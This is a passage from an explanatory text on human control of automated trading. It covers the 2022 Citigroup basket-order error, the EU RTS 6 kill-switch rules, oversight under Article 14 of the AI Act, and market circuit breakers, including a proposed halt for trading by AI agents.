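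Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted to prevent such gaps. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for people to control a system even when nobody is operating it. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

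B2C2's program did fairly well on both, if only B2C2's reasons count. Boonen wanted it to keep quoting and never to sell ether too cheaply, and it did that. He also understood how it worked. But when the program made its offer, it did not use prices from the 14 other exchanges it was connected to, and those prices mattered most to the people on the other side of the trade.

Quoine's exchange failed the tracking condition more clearly. A forced purchase is meant to recover a loan from the borrower's own assets, but the exchange kept buying long after those had run out. Tracing is harder to judge because the chief technology officer had designed the system and acknowledged the flaw in court, but had not recognised it beforehand. Nobody at either firm understood how the two programs would behave together.

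An AI agent might reverse this pattern. With access to other exchanges' prices, it could have noticed that a price of 10 bitcoin was absurd and paused, which Boonen's fixed rule could not do. It would then track human reasons better than his program did. But if it went ahead with the sale, it would be harder to find a person who understood why.

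## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and the warnings a trader overrode

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls stopped more than half of the order before trading began. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and share indexes in the Nordic countries briefly fell by 6.5% to 8%.

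The programs in the Quoine dispute traded while nobody was watching, but at Citigroup a trader clicked three times to approve the order. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly identical accounts of the morning.

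### A value in the quantity field

A client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. Citigroup would lose money if it bought the contracts and shares fell, so the trader set out to sell some European shares as a hedge. It was a public holiday in Britain, but the shares were listed in 13 other countries, where most exchanges were open.

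The hedge was a basket trade, which combines orders in many stocks, in this case 349. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out the amounts was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system. PTE accepted either the basket's value in dollars or a quantity, meaning a number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit was worth $7,684.40:

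58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The notices put the basket at $444 billion and do not explain the small difference.

The trader then checked the total in a field that normally multiplies the quantity by the index's last closing price. The data feed that supplied the price was down, so PTE used a default price of −1 and showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58,000,000, and the minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale. Several other fields showed the correct total, but the trader clicked "Execute" without checking them.

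Like B2C2's fallback price of 10 bitcoin, the −1 let the software carry on without market data. If PTE had left the field blank, the trader would at least have known that the check had not worked.

### 711 warnings in one window

At 8:56 a.m. PTE opened a window containing 711 warnings, one to a line. Only the first 18 were visible, and a trader had to scroll to read the rest, 18 at a time. The full list filled about 40 screens and, at two seconds a line, would have taken 24 minutes to read.

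Sixty-five of the warnings on the list reported hard blocks, meaning that PTE had automatically cancelled an order in a single stock because it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 646 were soft blocks, which appeared when an order in one stock exceeded $50 million or 30% of that stock's average daily trading, or when the whole basket exceeded $100 million.

The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling down the list, and PTE did not require anyone to read it first.

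The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom. It should have given the basket's total value, which the desk called the "wave notional". Instead, it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

PTE then opened a last window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total. That was almost 3,400 times what the trader intended to sell, but the trader clicked "OK".

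### How much each control stopped

The notices give two figures, $248 billion and $255 billion, for the orders Citigroup's controls stopped before trading began. The lower figure covers the 58 orders that PTE's hard blocks cancelled. The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's execution system, and the higher figure includes seven more, worth $7 billion, that it rejected. CitiSmart rejected those seven because some markets were closed for the holiday and some data was missing, so it might well have accepted them on an ordinary day.

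| Outcome | Orders | Value | Share of the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTE's hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion | 55.9% |
| CitiSmart rejected | 7 | $7 billion | 1.6% |
| CitiSmart suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion | 36.7% |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion | 5.5% |
| Citigroup sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The hard blocks caught only the largest orders. The trader had intended to sell about $166,000 of each stock on average, so the $2 billion limit was 12,000 times the average intended order. Merrill Lynch's limit of 5 million shares in a thinly traded stock had the same weakness.

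CitiSmart had several controls of its own, but they applied only after an order had started trading. Most of the suspensions came from a limit on how fast the system could send messages. Another control suspended eight orders because stock prices had moved too far. Neither control compared the size of the basket with what the desk normally sold.

The trader had also chosen a VWAP (volume-weighted average price) algorithm, which spreads each order over the day according to how much of the stock usually trades at each hour. Traders use it to get close to the day's average price. The algorithm greatly limited the damage, though it is not a safety device. Citigroup sold only 0.7% of the $189 billion in orders that reached it in just under 14 minutes.

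The suspensions helped keep the other 99.3% from being sold, but the slow schedule kept the orders small until the suspensions took effect. The schedule alone held back the $24.6 billion that no control had stopped. Because it relied on past trading patterns, a surge in trading would not have made it sell faster, whereas a surge did speed up the fund manager's program in the Flash Crash.

Even so, the $1.4 billion Citigroup sold was about 24 times the intended $58 million. If it sold at an even pace, it would have reached $58 million in the first 34 seconds.

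### Fourteen minutes of selling

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders hands over to another desk |
| 8:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 8:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms the order |
| 8:56:40 | Selling begins |
| 9:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the order |
| 9:31 | A risk team e-mails the covering desk about the alerts |

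In the first six seconds of selling, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for every order it had accepted, because each order was worth more than $25 million. The alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, which showed that they all came from one desk and one trader, but they did not stop any orders.

The team that normally watched that screen was on leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. The desk covering for it usually looked after clients' orders, and its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market. They called other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause but did not connect the fall with the alerts.

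A second team was responsible for spotting signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended for sending messages too fast. The team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown a $1.075 billion position that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and needed several attempts to cancel the order. If the $800 million came entirely from the mistaken basket, Citigroup sold another $600 million in the three and a half minutes between the trader opening the risk screen and cancelling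 the order.

Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges could not get an explanation quickly either, according to the exchange's announcement of its 2025 penalty, reproduced in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. They tried to call Citigroup's registered head of trading, who no longer held that job. Only because they kept asking did they learn the cause, about an hour after the trader had cancelled the order.

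According to the same announcement, the main indexes fell by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, and recovered after about seven minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4%. Treasury & Risk (2022) reported that the fall had at one point erased €300 billion of market value. Switzerland's main index lost only 1.6%, though some Swiss stocks moved sharply enough to trigger trading pauses.

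The FCA said only that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the falls. Nasdaq concluded that Citigroup, as the largest seller, had triggered them. Prices dropped within minutes of the first orders, which supports Nasdaq's conclusion. But prices seem to have recovered before the trader cancelled, so other traders' reactions probably affected both the fall and the recovery.

### The regulators' findings

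Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early. Exchanges in Stockholm, Helsinki and Zurich imposed much smaller fines. The Swiss decision does not name the firm, but Insurance Journal (2025) identified it as Citigroup.

Both UK regulators gave most weight to PTE's lack of a hard block on a basket's total value in London. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, and its $4 billion limit would have cancelled the entire basket. PTE did have a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

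Another control had become too loose. CitiSmart suspended an order if the stock's price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. A 5% threshold would probably have suspended many of the Nordic orders.

The regulators also criticised the design of the warning window and Citigroup's monitoring failures. Citigroup tested each system's controls separately but never tested what happened when a trader overrode a warning and the order moved on to the next system.

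The PRA's fine also reflected four years of earlier problems. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, and warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a warning window about price limits and sent a basket with limits that should not have applied. The trader said the window appeared often because of problems with data and price limits.

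In another Citigroup incident, a software change to one part of an order router disabled a control against duplicate orders in another part, and no one noticed. Four months later, in May 2021, Citigroup sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. A change to Knight Capital's order router had similarly disabled a safeguard elsewhere in the router.

Citigroup's traders could also loosen some limits themselves. Over about a year, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size of their automatic price quotes 985 times, including 31 increases. They made these changes without approval, unaware that the firm's policy required it.

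Citigroup argued in the Helsinki case that improving its controls after the incident did not prove the old ones inadequate, and the exchange's disciplinary committee agreed. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but it does little to excuse the lack of a basket limit in London. Citigroup had used one in New York for nine years, and it added one in London 11 days after the incident.

The new $4 billion limit is still loose. It is 69 times the sale the trader intended, so a mistaken basket worth $3.9 billion would pass. Spread over 349 stocks, that basket would average about $11 million a stock, far below the new single-stock limit of $250 million. The main safeguard against many such mistakes would again be a warning that the trader could override.

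### Blame and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, and they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full.

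Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots raised the nose so steeply that the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again.

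The Citigroup trader also relied on a misleading reading, and early accounts focused on the trader. The day after the incident, Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, reported that Citigroup had claimed responsibility for a mistake by one of its traders. When the UK regulators announced their fines two years later, Banking Dive quoted the firm as saying that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". The statement is accurate but omits that the same individual identified and corrected the error, while two monitoring teams missed it. Daily Investor's *The fat fingered trade that crashed European stocks* reports, without giving a reason, that the trader has since left Citigroup.

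The official decisions held Citigroup responsible for the error. The UK regulators fined the firm and did not name the trader. SIX Exchange Regulation's *Summary of the decision SaKo VI/2023 of November 9th, 2023* (2023) holds that a firm is responsible for its trader's actions. The Helsinki committee called the slip "quite easily recurring" and thought it reasonable to expect Citigroup's controls to catch it.

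These decisions are consistent with Elish's argument, which concerns public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has studied the causes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

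### What the trader could have known

Elish's idea fits the trader less well than it fits the pilots. The trader was not facing an emergency, knew the system and could have cancelled the order at almost no cost. Several fields on the entry screen showed the true total. Any warning that an order in a single stock exceeded $50 million should have alerted the trader to an error, because the whole basket was meant to total $58 million. The final window, which the trader was responsible for reading, contained only two figures, and one of them was $196 billion.

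This reply is persuasive about the final window but less convincing about the 711 warnings. If traders often see warnings about harmless orders, can dismiss hundreds with one click and never have to explain why, many will stop reading them. Citigroup's auditors had pointed out that nobody reviewed the overrides. The trader may deserve some blame for the $196 billion, but that doesn't reduce Citigroup's blame for a system in which one slip could send $189 billion of orders to an algorithm.

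The trader's three approvals also gave less protection than three independent checks would have, because each rested on the same belief that the basket was worth $58 million, which the faulty field had already seemed to confirm. A soft block can help someone who is unsure or has overlooked a limit, but it is less likely to stop someone who thinks they have already checked. Later EU guidance covers when trading firms should use hard and soft blocks. The alerts on the monitoring screen could have brought in someone who did not share the trader's belief, but only if that person had read them. People who approve the actions of AI agents can also give several approvals based on one mistaken belief.

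PTE might have caught the error by requiring the trader to type in the basket's total value before displaying it. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared that with the sum of the orders and blocked the basket. This step would take a few seconds for each basket and would not catch a trader who had the wrong amount in mind from the start, but unlike a click on "OK", it would have tested whether the trader knew the basket's actual value.

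## European kill-switch rules for trading algorithms

Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The same rules cover testing, limits and monitoring. A trading error at Citigroup in 2022 led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, to review how firms controlled their orders. ESMA published guidance in February 2026.

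Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. RTS 6, a technical standard that the European Commission (2016) adopted and the EU published as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the details. Britain kept its own copy when it left the EU.

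The American market access rule applies to the broker whose identifier is on the order. RTS 6 places similar duties on brokers that let clients trade under their identifier, but it also applies to the firm that runs the algorithm, and its requirements begin earlier, when the firm builds and tests the program.

### From testing to live trading

A firm must test a new or substantially updated algorithm away from its live systems and check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise its use. The firm must also record each material change to the software, who made it and who approved it.

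Another designated person must review any material change to the live systems before it happens. Knight Capital had no such second check when its technician missed one of eight servers. The plan was to update all eight, so a review beforehand might not have caught the mistake, and someone needed to check the servers after the update.

RTS 6 also requires "controlled deployment". Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must limit how many securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of venues it uses. A firm might start a new program on five shares at one exchange, with no position above €100,000, and raise the limits after a week without problems. Firms would be wise to enforce these limits outside the new program. At Knight, an old function sent the erroneous orders, so a limit written into the new code would not have restrained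 it.

Once the program is trading, its orders must pass five pre-trade controls: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes (in shares or contracts), message limits, and throttles on repeated executions. Most of these resemble the futures industry's limits.

Price collars must apply both to each order and over a period of time. In the earlier example, each sale was 4% below the last, so the share fell from $50 without any sale breaching the 5% limit. A second collar that refused any sale more than 10% below the price at the start of the hour would block the third sale, at $44.24.

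The looping program lost $400 a round, so a throttle set at 100 rounds would cap its losses at $40,000. But firms choose all these limits themselves, so an EU firm can set them too high, as Merrill Lynch did under the American rule.

People must also watch the trading as it happens. The British text, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, assigns this to the trader in charge of the algorithm and to either the risk management function or an independent control function. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact procedures periodically. In 2022, the Nordic exchanges tried to call a Citigroup head of trading who no longer held the job.

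### What the kill switch cancels

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of the venues it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others.

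ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the kill-switch rule, allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures. But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or close the positions they created, and it may not stop the program from sending more orders. If a faulty program sends 50 orders a second and a supervisor cancels them all but leaves it running, the program will send another 3,000 in the next minute. RTS 6 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing the remaining orders and positions.

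Cancelling orders can even leave a firm more exposed. Suppose a firm wants to buy €5 million of shares and sell €5 million of index futures, so that a general fall in the market would cost it little. One program buys the shares and another sells the futures. The share program starts to malfunction, and a supervisor cancels both programs' orders.

| | Shares bought | Futures sold | Shares without a hedge |
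|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | €5 million | €5 million | None |
| When the supervisor cancels | €3 million | €1 million | €2 million |

If share prices and the index then fall by 5%, the firm loses €150,000 on the shares and gains €50,000 on the futures, for a net loss of €100,000. The supervisor could have avoided this by cancelling all the share orders and leaving €2 million of the futures orders to trade. But this works only if the supervisor knows which program is at fault, and finding out takes time. If it were the futures program, leaving its orders in the market could make things worse.

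Firms therefore need to make some of these choices in advance. RTS 6 requires a written policy on when and how to use the kill switch, and a firm must be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading.

The kill switch could also conflict with the limit on messages, because that limit counts cancellations as well as new orders. A firm that tries to withdraw 10,000 orders at once may trigger the same limit as a runaway program. FIA recommends that a message cap never block a cancellation. RTS 6 has no explicit rule to this effect, but it requires firms to be able to cancel their orders "immediately", which they could hardly do if the cap blocked cancellations.

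### When a person approves the order

RTS 6 applies to algorithmic trading, which MiFID II defines as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual order parameters, such as price, quantity or timing, with "limited or no human intervention". A firm whose traders approve every order might therefore argue that its trading is not algorithmic and that RTS 6 does not apply.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects this argument. If a program set any parameter of the order other than the venue, a person's approval does not change that fact. The table applies ESMA's approach to some typical arrangements.

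| Arrangement | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| A program reports that a share looks cheap, and a trader decides everything about the order and enters it by hand | No |
| A trader sets the price, quantity and timing, and a program chooses only the exchange | No |
| A program proposes buying 4,000 shares at €50, and a trader clicks "approve" | Yes |
| A trader enters a parent order, and a program splits it into child orders | Yes |
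| A trader writes an order, and a program changes its price as the market moves | Yes |

ESMA's reading gives little weight to the words "limited or no human intervention". In the ordinary sense, a trader who independently works out the right price and quantity before approving a proposal has intervened quite a lot. The briefing is not binding, so a court could disagree.

ESMA has a good practical reason for its position, though. If human approval exempted an order from the rules, a firm could avoid them by adding an approval button. The Citigroup trader approved the mistaken basket three times, and automatic blocks still had to stop more than half of it.

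Other rules in RTS 6 do depend on human involvement. An algorithm that only decides what to buy or sell is exempt from the testing requirements if people carry out its orders manually. Firms that do no algorithmic trading do not need the five pre-trade controls, although ESMA still expects them to have some protection against erroneous orders.

ESMA considers an investment firm to be trading by algorithm if its AI agent proposes trades for a trader to approve. The rules apply to investment firms and members of trading venues, so they do not cover a private investor who uses an agent in the same way.

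### Limits that bind the trader

ESMA (2026) presented the briefing as guidance on areas where national regulators' practices had diverged. The briefing draws on a 2024 review in which ESMA and the national regulators found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading but did not always apply them robustly.

Firms must have hard blocks. Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance functions. Traders also may not split an order into smaller ones to evade a block. ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it.

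Even after a hard block, RTS 6 lets the firm submit the order in exceptional circumstances. The permission must be temporary and cover one specific trade. The risk management function has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it, so the decision passes from the person who wants to trade to people who feel less urgency about it.

Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. They should trigger at lower thresholds than hard blocks and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA suggests requiring traders to take an active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, a trader dismissed hundreds of soft blocks with one click.

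Retyping is an improvement, but it might not have caught that error, since the trader could have typed 58 million into the quantity field again. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to trigger an alert to monitoring staff, so they can check for unusual trading.

Size limits must cover the parent order as well as each child order. The exchange's checks in the Flash Crash did not cover the parent order. ESMA also expects firms to keep a running total of the child orders they send and ensure it never exceeds the parent order. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking this check.

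The guidance is less clear about baskets, the kind of order that prompted it. ESMA describes a parent order that a program slices into pieces, but Citigroup's order was a basket of 349 stocks. A firm could check the parent order in each stock and still have no limit on the basket. RTS 6 partly fills this gap by requiring controls, where appropriate, on the exposure of each trader, each desk and the whole firm. A desk limit of, say, $4 billion would have stopped Citigroup's basket even without a specific limit for baskets.

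ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and use the figures when they review their limits. A limit that has not triggered for years may suit the firm's trading, or it may be too loose to stop anything, so a count of zero is a reason to check it.

### Suppliers and small changes

An investment firm that buys trading software or hires another company to run it remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. ESMA says the firm must be able to inspect the algorithm's test records and to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The firm should also help set the limits, since the supplier doesn't know how much risk the firm is willing to take.

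When one investment firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm's algorithm executes them, both firms must comply. A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must apply its own controls to their orders, and only the broker may change those controls. This is close to the American requirement of "direct and exclusive control".

RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm again after a substantial update. ESMA defines a material change broadly, as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour or risk. Examples include switching data suppliers, changing an alert threshold and retraining a machine-learning model. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

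Suppose a firm allows its program to make up 5% of the trading in a share, and raises that figure by a tenth every month:

5% × 1.1¹² ≈ 15.7%

After a year of 10% monthly increases, the program trades at about three times its original share of the market, although no single adjustment looked important. The firm will always find a 10% change if it compares each version with the one before, but after two months it will find a 21% change if it compares the current version with the last one it tested.

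ESMA does not say how much these small changes must add up to before a firm has to test again. Its definition could be read to cover each of them, since each alters the program's behaviour, but daily retesting would be impractical for a model that adjusts daily. Firms will have to choose a threshold and defend it to their regulator.

### Signals from AI models

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. In the 2026 briefing, ESMA observes that some firms now use AI to produce trading signals, and a conventional algorithm then acts on them, often with no human intervention. A signal might be a forecast that a share will rise or a measure of how worried the news sounds. ESMA's examples of AI include deep learning, generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

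When a model's signal feeds straight into a trading algorithm, the model helps determine the orders. Firms should therefore not limit their controls to the conventional algorithm. When they set pre-trade controls, they should consider the full range of signals their systems might act on and whether the technology is deterministic. ESMA allows a firm to treat the signal as mere information when it goes to a trader who then decides and trades by hand.

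Suppose a model misreads a news report and switches its signal from "buy" to "sell" for 300 stocks at once. The conventional execution algorithm then sends an order to sell €1 million of each. Every order may be normal in size and close to the market price, but together they come to €300 million. A firm that had tested only the execution algorithm might find nothing wrong, because the algorithm followed the signal correctly. The need for a limit on total selling would be clear if the firm had considered the signal as well.

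ESMA asks national regulators to check how firms have considered AI in the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 requires, but it does not set separate limits for AI. Because compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This may be hard for a large neural network, because its developers often can't trace why it produced a particular output.

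### The stop function in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

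| | RTS 6, Article 12 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The firm that trades | Mainly the provider that develops the system |
| What it covers | Any trading algorithm, with or without AI | High-risk AI systems only |
| What a person must be able to do | Cancel unexecuted orders immediately | Understand, override and halt the system |
| When it applies | Since January 2018 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

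Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that builds a high-risk system and uses it itself has both the builder's and the user's duties.

A "safe state" requires more than RTS 6's kill switch, which only cancels orders. A robot arm can reach a safe state by stopping, but a complete stop is not safe for the firm with €2 million of unhedged shares. Someone would have to decide beforehand which trades the system should finish.

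Article 14 was due to apply to the main list of high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, moved the date to December 2, 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the duties start on August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The delay covers most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

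Article 14 will not apply to trading algorithms when any of these dates arrives, because AI trading is not on the high-risk list. The list covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and deciding who gets a loan. The Act's test for adding a use is whether it threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A trading program mainly threatens its owner's money and orderly markets, and MiFID II already covers those risks. That is probably why legislators left trading out, though a severe crash would also harm people's savings.

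ESMA notes that the list is reviewed annually, so this could change. For now, an AI trading system that deals directly with people may have to meet the Act's lighter transparency rules, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

### British rules since Brexit

Britain has changed its version of RTS 6 very little. The FCA's text of the kill-switch article dates from January 1, 2021, just after the UK stopped applying EU law. In October 2025 the FCA amended the article on annual self-assessment to refer to its own handbook for the definition of a risk management function, but the assessment itself is much the same.

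The UK's kill-switch rule appears to be staying as it is. The FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), a list of forthcoming changes published in May, includes no reform of RTS 6 in its plans for wholesale markets. That summer the FCA proposed moving RTS 7, the corresponding standard for trading venues, into its handbook and abolishing RTS 8, which concerns market making, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

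The FCA has paid more attention to whether firms follow the existing rules. In August 2025 it published a review of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that some firms had no formal written procedure for deploying algorithms, and that it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for a control. This confusion could delay a firm's response in an emergency, since staff may have to work out who decides whether to stop trading.

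Banks have had similar problems. A November 2 update to the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) listed algorithmic trading controls among its key areas. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported that the FCA had found failures that led to unnoticed monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions.

### Do kill switches work?

RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. This should ensure that somebody can stop the trading, but RTS 6 doesn't specify who may use the switch, so each firm decides whether a junior employee may do so without asking a manager. Requiring several approvals may prevent unnecessary shutdowns, but it may also delay a shutdown that is needed.

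Firms must test the switch at least once a year, as part of a stress test of their trading systems and controls. The stress test uses twice the firm's highest number of messages and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months. Firms must also test their plans for disruptions every year, including the policy on using the switch.

These tests can show that the software copes with heavy traffic. They reveal less about how people would act in a real incident, because staff in a planned exercise know that they are supposed to press the button and that no client will lose business if they do, assurances that Knight's staff did not have. The stress test must also avoid affecting live systems, so it may miss a fault that exists only in those systems.

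Public evidence of how firms use kill switches is limited, partly because Article 12 does not require them to publish each use. In one documented case, in 2017, staff at Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to activate the firm's kill switch. RTS 6 did not yet apply and the trading system was working normally, so the case provides little evidence of how fast a firm would stop a program that was losing money.

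Citigroup's error happened after the rules took effect, but the trader cancelled the basket through the desk's ordinary order system. Cancelling withdrew $24.6 billion of orders but did not reverse the $1.4 billion of share sales Citigroup had already made.

Both cases suggest that the delay before someone uses a kill switch matters more than how quickly the switch works. At Knight's average pace, a firm would build up about $12 million of unwanted positions in the five seconds RTS 6 allows for an alert, and another $148 million for every minute staff then spent deciding.

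A firm could remove that delay by connecting the kill switch to a loss limit, so that the software cancels all orders as soon as losses reach, say, €1 million. RTS 6 already requires a similar control for repeated executions, a throttle that automatically disables a strategy. But an automatic kill switch would sometimes respond to a false alarm, such as a wrong price in a data feed, and could leave a healthy firm with a partly completed hedge. The firm would then need someone on duty to complete it quickly by hand.

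## Circuit breakers and the proposal to halt trading by AI agents

A firm's kill switch stops only that firm's orders, whereas a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of a similar safeguard for AI that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

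Nobody has tried halting trading by AI agents, but American exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988. They adopted them after the Dow fell 22.6% in a single day in October 1987. Later breakers worked badly in the US in 2015 and in China in 2016, and better in the US in 2020.

### When every firm is within its limits

Suppose 100 investment firms each have a 5% chance of selling $50 million of shares on any given day. If they decide independently, about five of them sell on a typical day, for a total of $250 million, and 20 or more almost never sell on the same day. Now suppose all 100 follow the same AI model, which produces the same decision for each of them from the same news. On average, none of them sells on 19 days out of 20, and on the remaining day they all sell, putting $5 billion of shares on the market.

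Each firm's sale is the same size in both cases, so a limit of $100 million per firm does not block any of the sales. Nobody has a reason to use a kill switch either, because no system is malfunctioning. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar warning made in November 2026 by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee said AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended.

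A circuit breaker responds to prices, so it can halt trading without anyone identifying a culprit. But it also stops people with good reason to trade, including buyers who might have ended a fall in prices.

### American price bands and thresholds

In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement for the five-minute trading pauses for single stocks introduced after the Flash Crash. The new mechanism, called "limit up-limit down", prevents trades outside a moving price band.

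The band is centred on a share's average price over the previous five minutes. It generally extends 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very low-priced shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer falls to $95 and buyers don't take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

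The market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 with its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Level if the last close was 6,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | The market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% thresholds can each stop trading only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. They took effect in 2013, replacing thresholds based on the Dow. The lowest of those was 10%, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach.

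### Over a thousand halts in August 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, American shares opened sharply lower amid worries about China's economy. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price, according to the summary of an SEC staff study in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

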